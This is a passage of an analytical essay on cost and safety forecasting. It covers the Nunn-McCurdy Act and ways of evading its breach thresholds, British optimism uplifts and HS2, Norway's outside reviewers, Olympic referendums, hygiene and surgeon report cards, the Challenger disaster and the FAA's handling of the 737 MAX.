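Frequent waivers also weaken the rule before any breach happens. Suppose an honest estimate gives a weapon a 60% chance of approval, and a low estimate gives it a 90% chance but makes a critical breach certain. If the Pentagon terminates one program in eight after such a breach, the low estimate gives the weapon a 0.9 × 7/8 = 79% chance of surviving. The honest estimate gives it better odds only if the chance of termination is above 1 − 60/90, or one in three. These approval rates are invented, and a sponsor would also want to avoid the delay and embarrassment of a breach. But with termination this rare, most of the deterrence has to come from the embarrassment, which McCurdy was relying on in 1982.

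### Ways around the threshold

For more than 20 years the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising the baseline. A unit that cost 100 could rise in cost by 14% three times, with a new baseline after each rise, and end up costing 148 without ever exceeding a 15% threshold. Congress closed this gap in its defence act for 2006 by adding the original baseline as a second test, under which the same weapon would have a significant breach. Eleven programs that had not been in breach under the old rule were in breach under the new one, and 13 of the 17 breaches in the reports for 2005 were against an original baseline.

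Managers can also change what they buy. The manager of the Marine Corps's AH-1Z attack helicopter program reportedly said it had cut its order from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". A smaller order usually raises the unit cost, because fewer units share the cost of development, so this can work only if the cancelled units are much more expensive than the rest.

Some cost growth never triggers the act. By 2016 the estimates for the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by 22.9% and 24.0%, but the act applies to the whole class of ships, which had not breached the act's limits. The act also excludes operating costs, which analysts estimate make up two-thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost. The Pentagon tracks those costs separately, and GAO's *DOD Identified Critical Cost Growth, and the Army Should Take Action* (2026) reports that it found critical growth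 in 14 of the 36 systems it reviewed for 2023 and 2024. Smaller programs and many on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route are also exempt. In 2011 GAO noted that the Missile Defense Agency's programs did not report breaches either.

### What the rule does achieve

Some breaches are poor evidence of mismanagement. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, an artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264 because it thought it needed fewer. The cost per shell rose by nearly 200%, a critical breach, even though the program's total cost fell by 36%. Terminating Excalibur for that breach would have made little sense. Since 2012, a program that breaches after an order cut has been able to keep its milestone approval if its unit cost would barely have grown without the cut and cost problems did not cause the cut.

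The Pentagon has also used cuts in quantity as an excuse for breaches. It said the DDG-1000 destroyer breached in 2009 because the Navy had cut the order from ten ships to three. In its own root-cause analysis, it also cited the program's dependence on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start. GAO suggested looking at development costs alone, which don't depend on the number of units. By that measure, nine programs that had never breached would have had a critical breach in 2009.

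A program that breaches must be restructured if it isn't terminated. GAO thinks Sentinel's breach gave the Air Force a chance to fix problems with the program's design tools, performance requirements and silos. It is less clear whether restructuring makes the next estimate more accurate. Of the 47 programs that breached between 1997 and 2009, 18 breached more than once, but most of those breaches came before restructuring was compulsory.

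The best defence of the act is that it may prevent breaches. Around 2010 the Joint Staff, which supports the heads of the armed services, began reviewing some programs when their cost reached 10% above the current baseline or 25% above the original one. A fall in breaches could mean that managers cut costs in time, or that they stayed under the threshold by reducing the order. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service noted that Pentagon data also seemed to show slower cost growth, which suggests that the fall was not all evasion. But it found few analysts who credited the act. Other possible causes are tighter budgets, fewer new programs and better estimates.

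### Proposals and the 2026 defence act

POGO calls the certification a "box-checking exercise" and proposes four changes. It wants the Pentagon to notify Congress sooner, report on individual ships and include operating costs. It also wants to require Congress's approval for a program to continue after a critical breach, or at least after repeated breaches. The Pentagon objects to earlier notice because first indications can be wrong and its leaders need time to bring costs down. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the other three proposals.

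Recent legislation has mostly favoured speed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, made equipping the armed forces "expeditiously" an objective of the acquisition system, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). A House Armed Services Committee summary shows that the act also exempted smaller programs from some rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects the act's higher thresholds to leave fewer programs under stringent requirements. The Nunn-McCurdy certification was still a requirement in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

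POGO's proposal for a vote in Congress would take the waiver decision away from the department that wants the weapon, but it probably would not have stopped Sentinel. In the same 2026 act, almost two years after the breach, Congress reaffirmed its minimum of 400 missiles and required the Air Force to spread them across at least 450 silos.

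## Where a known record did change decisions

Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the department that wants a weapon can waive the rule that would stop it. Other arrangements better separate the people who want a project from the people who judge its cost. Britain makes sponsors raise their cost estimates, and Norway has outside reviewers examine projects before parliament votes. Several cities have let taxpayers vote on Olympic bids, and some American authorities have published ratings of restaurants and surgeons. Some of these arrangements improved budgets and some stopped projects, but the surgeon ratings probably harmed the patients they were meant to help.

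### Britain's compulsory uplifts

In 2003 the British government made optimism uplifts compulsory for Treasury projects above £40m and transport projects above £5m. The main test of whether this worked is *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which covers 39 British transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. For the period before the rule, Park used the average from Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects. Park also collected 68 American transport projects, whose sponsors simulated each project's own risks instead of using a reference class.

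| Projects | Number | Mean cost overrun | Finished within budget | Intended share within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, before the rule | 50 | 38% | – | – |
| British, after the rule | 39 | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| American | 68 | 8% | 53% | 70% |

The fall from 38% to 5% is large, but the two British groups contain different kinds of project. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which overrun less than most other types. The earlier 50 were a mix of public works. Park could not rebuild a matching sample because British departments keep project records for only about six years.

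Park counted only finished projects and measured their costs from the point when the design was complete. This leaves out cost growth during planning, projects that governments abandoned, and projects so late that they were still under construction in 2019. Individual results also varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over. With that much variation among 39 projects, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 8% under to 18% over, which is still well below 38%.

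The American comparison is weaker. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70% chance of success, the British projects did significantly better overall, but the difference for roads alone was not significant by Park's own test.

The uplift may account for most of the improvement. The 2004 guidance set the road uplift at 15% for an even chance of staying within budget. If sponsors added 15% and then overran the raised budget by 5%, the final cost was about 21% above their original estimate. The average overrun for roads in the international data is similar, at 16% to 24% depending on the sample. This rough calculation suggests that engineers still underestimated costs by about as much as before, and that budgets became more accurate because the rule raised them.

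More accurate budgets help because a sponsor that has set aside enough money doesn't need a rescue. But Park's data can't show whether the uplifts led any government to refuse a project, because the sample includes only projects that were built.

The Department for Transport reached a similar result for railways around 2016. Its *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reported that the uplifts and contingencies then in use gave fairly accurate estimates, which rose by only 7% on average between project stages. The underlying research excluded unfinished projects, including a large group of rail upgrades then under way. A later revision, Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, filled part of the gap in the evidence by adding estimates from the earlier stages of a business case, when costs tend to grow most.

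In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found a generally positive but mixed record. Many of the positive results come from applying it to projects that had already finished, which shows that it would have predicted costs well but not that it would have worked under the political pressures of a real approval. A researcher who followed a multibillion-kroner Danish project for several years found that the method did not make its estimates more accurate, because the people producing them still had a stake in the result. In Iceland, the method added little because the road authority's estimates were already good.

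A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank examined how uplifts affected choices as well as estimates. Uplifts screened out some dams that would have lost money but also some that were worth building, and the dams did no better economically overall. The review also cites several papers that warn that sponsors may lower their first estimates to offset the uplift. Park's data contain little sign of this, since sponsors who did so would have kept overrunning by as much as before.

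### High Speed Two

High Speed Two (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is by far the largest project to have used the British method, but the method did not produce an adequate budget. For most of the 2010s, HS2's planners replaced the standard percentages with their own detailed risk assessments, as TIE had done for the Edinburgh tram. The estimate for the London–Birmingham section rose from £21.6bn in 2012 to £46.3bn in 2020, in 2022 prices, according to *What went wrong with HS2* (2025).

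The UK government had switched to the outside view by the time it approved full construction of HS2's first phase in April 2020. *Full business case HS2 Phase One* relied mainly on a reference class of 526 projects assembled by Oxford consultants. The estimate was £35bn in 2019 prices. Based on those projects, an even chance of staying within budget required adding 18% to the costs still to come, or £5bn, so the government gave the company building the railway a target of £40bn. A 75% chance required adding 37%, or £10bn, so the government set the total budget at £45bn. The department considered it "uneconomic" to set aside any more.

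In May 2026 the government put the cost at £87.7bn to £102.7bn, mostly in recent prices. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives the equivalent in 2019 prices as £70.9bn to £82.2bn, which is 58% to 83% above the 2020 budget. Since the uplifts applied only to future spending, the 2020 figures imply that about £27bn of the estimate was still to come. That part of the work is now on course to cost at least 2.3 times its estimate. Neither a 37% uplift nor the 68% that the 2004 guidance gave for a 90% chance of staying within budget on rail projects would cover that increase.

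One project can't refute a forecast that allowed a one-in-four chance of exceeding the budget, and overruns have fat tails. But an uplift also depends on the estimate it is applied to. HS2 Ltd, the company building the line, attributes about a third of the cost increase to inflation, another third to underestimating the work, most of the rest to inefficient construction, and about a tenth to necessary works left out of the original plan. In principle the uplift covers such omissions, because the reference class includes projects that had them, but it can't cover an estimate much less complete than theirs. HS2's chief executive concluded in 2025 that construction had begun too soon.

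The corrected budget also made little difference to the decision. In one scenario of the 2020 business case, the benefits were only about 1.2 times the costs, even with wider effects on the economy included. According to the National Audit Office, the department has calculated that the ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4 if it had known the current costs then. The department classes that as poor value.

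The same department now puts the ratio for completing the railway at between 1.5 and 6.4. Following Treasury rules, the department leaves out the money already spent, and it counts the cost of restoring the land if the government cancelled. The transport secretary, Alexander (2026), warned in a statement on the new costs, *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, that cancelling could cost as much as finishing. By March 2026 the government had spent £44.2bn on the London–Birmingham line.

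Rising costs did stop part of HS2. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cancelled the sections north of Birmingham, citing the cost. Construction there had not started, so the government had paid only for land and preparatory work. The remaining line was worth less without those sections, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2024 that it was very poor value for money. The committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) repeats that finding.

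### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway had several large project overruns in the 1990s. *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen, 2025) describes how the national audit office criticised them and a group of officials from several ministries examined 11 projects. The group found that projects had grown in scope and that planning and contracts had cost more than expected. In 2000 the government began requiring outside experts to check the cost estimate and delivery plan before parliament voted on a large project.

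The rule now covers state projects above NOK 1bn (roughly $100m), or NOK 300m for IT, according to Svejvig (2025). Reviewers check a project twice, first when the government is choosing between basic concepts and again before parliament decides on funding. They come from seven consortia that have signed a framework agreement with the finance ministry, which NTNU's *Concept Research Programme* describes as the fifth of its kind. A ministry that proposes a project therefore has to accept a reviewer from the finance ministry's list.

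The Norwegian government's *The State Project Model* (2025) explains how the budget follows from the review. Analysts estimate the basic costs, add a risk analysis and produce a range of possible final costs. Parliament normally sets the budget at P85, the amount with an 85% chance of being enough, minus the value of a "reduction list" of parts of the project that managers could drop if money ran short. The managers work towards a lower target, P50, which they have an even chance of meeting.

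Concept, a research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), has compared these figures with final costs. Its *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025) reports that 94 projects ended on average 4.4% above the P50 target, and that 41% of them finished below it. The average project finished 4.8% under budget. A few large overruns can pull up the average, so the 41% is better evidence that the targets are still a little low. With 94 projects, though, the difference from 50% could be chance. *In search of success* (Welde, 2025) reports that most projects finish within budget and that large overruns are rare.

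These results are far better than those of most countries, and it is hard to credit them to one part of the system. Like the simulation that failed in Edinburgh, Norway's method starts from the risks of the project at hand and doesn't require an uplift from a reference class. The obvious difference is that TIE's own staff chose the assumptions, while in Norway a reviewer with no stake in the project can challenge them. Welde and Klakegg studied 96 Norwegian projects and argue in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* that better estimating combined with outside review can significantly reduce overruns.

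Denmark uses a simpler method for roads, railways and public buildings. Its transport ministry adds a fixed reserve of 50% at the first review and 30% at the second, or 15% for roads, as Svejvig shows. Sponsors can't argue the percentage down, but it doesn't vary with a project's difficulty.

There is no control group for Norway, and the 11 projects from the 1990s are a poor baseline because officials were investigating a problem. The comparisons also start at parliament's vote, so they miss any cost growth between the first idea and the final proposal. Welde is appropriately cautious in writing that the process "may stop weak project proposals". As in Britain, researchers can show that the budgets are realistic much more easily than they can show that the government turned down a project because of a realistic budget.

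### When the people who pay can refuse

The IOC awarded the 1976 Winter Games to Denver in 1970. Opponents in Colorado, led by state legislator Richard Lamm, collected enough signatures for a ballot measure barring the state from spending money on the Games, and in November 1972 about 60% of voters supported it. The organisers had no other way to pay, so Denver gave up the Games and Innsbruck staged them. The estimated cost had risen steeply since the bid, but many opponents cared at least as much about development in the mountains.

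In November 2015, 51.6% of Hamburg's voters rejected a bid for the 2024 Summer Games. The city had put the total cost at €11.2bn, of which taxpayers would have paid €7.4bn. It hoped the federal government would cover €6.2bn of the taxpayers' share, but the federal government had not agreed. Voters had also seen the public cost of the city's new concert hall, the Elbphilharmonie, rise from €77m to €789m, and it still hadn't opened. But the vote took place two weeks after the terrorist attacks in Paris, when the city was also struggling to house refugees, so it is hard to know how much the overruns mattered. On the same day, about two-thirds of voters in Kiel, which would have hosted only the sailing, supported the bid.

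Boston is a clearer case because the mayor cited the guarantee as his reason for refusing to sign. In July 2015 Marty Walsh said he would not sign a contract that made taxpayers liable for overruns, and the US Olympic Committee dropped the bid the same day. Los Angeles replaced it. Oslo voters narrowly approved a bid for the 2022 Winter Games in 2013, but the national government refused the guarantee a year later. Voters rejected bids in Kraków for the same Games and in Calgary for 2026.

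These refusals protected the cities that made them, but they did not make Olympic forecasts more accurate. After Oslo, Kraków, Stockholm and Lviv withdrew from bidding for the 2022 Winter Games, the IOC could choose only between Beijing and Almaty. Beijing won and had a cost overrun of 149%. When cautious cities drop out, the remaining bidders tend to be those least worried about the cost or least answerable to taxpayers.

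A government can also cancel after winning the right to host. The Australian state of Victoria agreed in April 2022 to host the 2026 Commonwealth Games, at an estimated cost of A$2.6bn. In July 2023 its premier, Daniel Andrews, withdrew, saying that the cost could exceed A$6bn. Victoria paid A$380m in compensation, and its auditor-general later put the total cost of not holding the Games at A$589m. The auditor-general also concluded that the government had overstated the estimate it used to justify withdrawing. Withdrawing still cost much less than hosting probably would have, because the state had barely started to build. Glasgow took on a smaller version of the event.

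In 2013 Munich's voters rejected a bid for the 2022 Winter Games, but in October 2025 about 66% of those voting supported a bid for the 2036, 2040 or 2044 Summer Games. The new plan relied heavily on venues built for the 1972 Olympics, which is a sensible reason to expect a lower cost. But sponsors usually give reasons like this for treating their project as an exception, and reusing venues did not keep the cost of the 2024 Paris Games close to the bid. Voting lets people reject a bid, but it doesn't give them a better estimate of what the Games will cost.

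### Grades for restaurants and surgeons

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, displayed at the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared cities within the county that adopted the rule at different times. It found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of how publishing information can make people safer.

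Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-analysed the evidence on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They traced the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had hit southern California particularly hard and was receding as the grades came in. Once they allowed for this, they found no convincing evidence that grading had reduced illness. Restaurants and customers may still have responded to the grades, but higher scores don't necessarily mean safer food, especially when a restaurant loses its A if the inspector gives it 89 instead of 90.

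Report cards on heart surgeons show what can go wrong when the people being rated can influence their own record. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass patients, by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things the adjustment leaves out. A surgeon could therefore improve a rating by operating better or by turning down patients who seemed likely to die.

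In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They included people who might have needed surgery but never had it, because death rates among operated patients alone would have hidden the effect. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Sicker patients did become more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was a benefit, but overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run. New York's published death rates fell over the same period, so anyone relying on them would have thought the policy was working.

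### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on five features. It lists HS2 separately from other British transport projects because the results were so different.

| Case | Who measures | Who decides | Who pays | If nobody intervenes | When outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British transport uplifts | Sponsor, with a standard uplift | Ministers or local councils | National and local taxpayers | The uplift applies | After several years |
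| HS2 | HS2 Ltd, with consultants setting the uplift | Ministers | National taxpayers | Construction continues | After about 20 years |
| Norwegian projects | Sponsor, then outside reviewers | Parliament | National taxpayers | No vote without a review | After several years |
| Olympic votes and withdrawals | Bid team | Voters, mayors or governments | Mostly the same public | The bid or the Games go ahead | After seven years or more |
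| Victoria 2026 | State government | State government | State taxpayers | The Games go ahead | After four years |
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Customers | Customers | The restaurant stays open | Within months |
| Surgeons' report cards | State governments | Surgeons and patients | Patients and insurers | Surgery continues | After a year or more |

Independent measurement seems to matter most for budget accuracy. Norway has it, and its budgets hold up well. HS2 had it only in part, because outside consultants supplied the uplift but HS2 Ltd supplied most of the underlying estimate. The surgeons' record was official and public, but it misled people because surgeons could choose which patients entered it.

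Accurate measurement doesn't seem to stop projects by itself. The clearest refusals came when the people deciding would also have paid, as in Denver and Boston. They didn't need a precise forecast, only the knowledge that Olympic costs tend to rise and that their city would have to cover the increase. By contrast, ministers who approve a railway spread its cost over the whole country and several future governments. Victoria's government had a stronger reason to reconsider than those ministers, because it would have had to pay from its own budget in less than three years.

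Fast outcomes don't ensure that errors are corrected quickly. Restaurants received new scores within months, but researchers still took 16 years to correct the claim about illness. Railways take a decade or more to build, but Britain can set its uplifts before a new railway opens because they are based on finished projects. People in a slow field can learn from past projects if somebody keeps the records, which the British government often failed to do.

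Timing matters more than any of these, at least for stopping a project. Denver, Hamburg, Boston and Victoria all pulled out before the main construction began, and the British government cancelled the northern part of HS2 at the same stage. Opponents can sometimes overcome an unfavourable default, as they did in Denver and Victoria, where the Games would have gone ahead if nobody had acted, but they had to do it while leaving was still cheap. The southern part of HS2 had worse value for money than its sponsors had promised, a public record of rising estimates and several critical official reviews, but by 2026 the government had spent £44.2bn on it.

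## Safety decisions taken against a known failure rate

Rare accidents are harder to learn from than cost overruns because most risky decisions turn out well. If a launch has a 1% chance of killing its crew, the decision to launch will seem right about 99 times in 100, so an organisation can dismiss a correct failure rate for years without appearing to be wrong. NASA did this with the Space Shuttle. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the Boeing 737 MAX in service after a crash, although its own analysts expected more crashes unless Boeing changed the design.

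### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

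Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, because the count included the early flights of new rockets. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight.

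NASA objected that those rockets had been unmanned. For a manned vehicle, it wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be. NASA rejected the reference class on the grounds that its project was different, as TIE had done with the Edinburgh tram. It offered its history of successful flights instead.

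The estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied almost as much. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again gave 1 in 100,000. Feynman suggested that the managers either were reassuring the government to protect their funding or sincerely believed the number, but he did not settle on one explanation. Researchers offer the same two explanations, strategic misrepresentation and optimism bias, for forecasts that underestimate costs.

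### What 24 safe flights can show

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is

P(no failure in *n* flights) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

A rocket that fails 1 time in 25 has a 38% chance (0.96^24) of 24 successes in a row. A rocket with two boosters that each fail 1 time in 50 has almost the same chance, so the shuttle's clean record was consistent with that of mature solid rockets.

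| Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 5.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the risk after a clean record. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of no failures solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n*

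95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 24 safe flights, the upper bound on the risk is about 12%. The true risk may have been lower, but the flights alone could not rule out 12%. To support the managers' figure in this way, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches. Any case for a lower risk needed other evidence, such as an understanding of how the parts fail.

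The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That loss rate, 1 in 68, is close to the engineers' estimate. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The rocket base rate of 1 in 50 was less accurate than the engineers' estimate. At that rate, about five of the shuttle's 270 boosters would have destroyed a vehicle, but only one did, although NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger. The base rate was too pessimistic by a factor of a few, while the managers' estimate was too optimistic by a factor of more than a thousand.

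The rule of three also shows how long it takes to establish that something is safe. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles, the distance that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

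Many safe cars would also fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one that is twice as safe has a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone could not prove safety before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so driverless cars' records become informative about injuries much sooner, and the equivalent test takes only about four million miles.

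Frequent minor failures can reveal a danger long before there are enough disasters to estimate how often they happen. The space shuttle had such failures, but NASA treated them as reassuring.

### Normalisation of deviance

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the boosters. The design did not allow for erosion of the rings, but on several flights hot gas eroded them or leaked past. Engineers tried repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely.

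On one earlier flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. NASA concluded that it had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so there is no safety factor, even though the bridge has not fallen down.

Engineers warned before Challenger's launch that the cold could stop the O-rings from sealing, but they lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. Nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold, so the 24 earlier flights provided very little evidence about the risk, and the missing data should have counted against launching. Instead, launching was the default, and the engineers had to prove their case overnight.

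The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the process that led to this decision the normalisation of deviance. She describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years, in which a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the accepted limit moved far from the original design without anybody deciding to move it that far. The Pentagon's revisable cost baselines once allowed the same kind of drift.

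Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan disagreed about what the participants thought they were doing. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote, as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced engineers and managers that the shuttle was safe. The two accounts are compatible, since people can sincerely accept a bad argument. But if Vaughan is right, punishing reckless managers would not have prevented the accident, because the managers did not think they were being reckless.

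This mistake is easy to make because each safe flight is evidence of safety, but it is only weak evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks eroded rings are equally likely to be harmless or to destroy 1 flight in 25. One safe flight should lower the engineer's probability that the rings are dangerous from 50% to 49%, and 24 safe flights should lower it to 27%. If an unexpected kind of damage is twice as likely on a dangerous design as on a harmless one, seeing it once should cancel out the evidence from about 17 safe flights. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a record of survived warnings should not have reassured NASA much.

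NASA's rules for the main engines changed in a similar way. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failing. It later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. It defended this by citing one pump that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, it stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

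Feynman did not find this drift everywhere. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as serious. It had found only about six unexpected errors in these tests. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

Vaughan's concept may explain disasters a little too easily. Engineers must accept some anomalies or nothing would fly, and an investigator who starts from an accident already knows which anomaly mattered. The best evidence that the concept isn't just hindsight is that NASA lost Columbia seven years after her book first came out. In a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) describes a similar decision-making process behind that accident.

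### A record borrowed from an older aircraft

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the 12th derivative of that design. Its engines were larger than those of the previous version and sat higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high, and could do so repeatedly.

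Half a century of flying had produced a great deal of evidence about the parts that the MAX shared with older 737s, but none about MCAS. The total risk of a modified aircraft is the risk from what stayed the same plus the risk from what changed, including any effect of the changes on the old parts. A predecessor's record can put a limit on only the first of these. For the new part, *n* is zero. (The same problem arises when an AI developer cites the behaviour of earlier models in support of a new one.)

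Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as nearly the same aircraft as earlier 737s, because airlines could then move pilots to it with little extra training. It asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed in 2016. After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS was "a little bit of software".

The FAA had not examined MCAS closely either. According to Insurance Journal (2020), an inspector general found that the agency at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then late in the process delegated final approval back to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash. A later audit, which HSToday summarises, found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models.

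### The December 2018 analysis

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. According to FAA (2022), the agency concluded from this that an average crew that knew nothing about the problem could handle it with existing procedures.

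By then two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The FAA's next analysis still assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If that were true, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2%. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the FAA was studying them because one had ended in a crash, but they gave little reason to be confident in the 1-in-100 assumption.

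An FAA analysis dated 3 December 2018 projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the 737 MAX fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It assumed the fleet would eventually have 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years. It also took into account an emergency directive the FAA had already issued, which told pilots how to respond but did not mention MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls this gambling with the public's safety.

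The figure of 15 crashes covers 30 years, but the FAA never planned to leave the fault in place that long. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15 crashes is about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would total some 230 aircraft-years, so the analysis implied a roughly 2% chance that another MAX would crash before the fix. This calculation ignores changes in fleet size, but the answer is a few per cent at most. Accepting that risk is debatable, but it is much easier to understand than accepting 15 crashes.

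The main weakness was the assumption about pilots, since the projected risk rises in direct proportion to the share who fail. If 1 crew in 10 would have failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20%, and if half would have failed, a crash was more likely than not. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this test with the FAA or the airlines.

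Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The December analysis implied about a 1% chance of a second crash so soon. The crash was therefore strong evidence that the analysis was wrong, even before anyone knew its cause.

The FAA waited for evidence of the cause. On 12 March its acting head said that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". By then authorities in at least ten countries, including China, Britain and Germany, had grounded the plane. The FAA grounded the fleet the next day, after satellite data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways and a part from the wreckage showed that MCAS could have been active.

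Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. A draft analysis put the risk at 13 times the agency's guideline, and one estimate gave a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to AP (2023). That estimate is about 40 times the rate implied by the December analysis. AP reported that senior officials had overruled the engineers. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* interprets the same inspector general's report as showing that officials were waiting for better data and did not override a recommendation. Either way, the FAA treated uncertainty as a reason to keep the plane flying for three days after a second crash, much as NASA had treated it as a reason to launch Challenger.

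The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Yet a draft FAA review in February 2019 had found that Boeing broke no rules over MCAS. The committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate.

The committee could not establish which senior officials had known about the December analysis. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was unfamiliar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to its leaders as a "one-off". So the FAA had a forecast and the power to act on it, but its senior officials may not have seen the forecast.

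### What commercial aviation does differently

Commercial aviation has advantages that the shuttle programme lacked. Airliners fly so often that a serious fault usually shows up within months or years, while the shuttle flew 135 times in three decades. Aviation also defines failure more strictly. Feynman noted that the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure when NASA no longer did.

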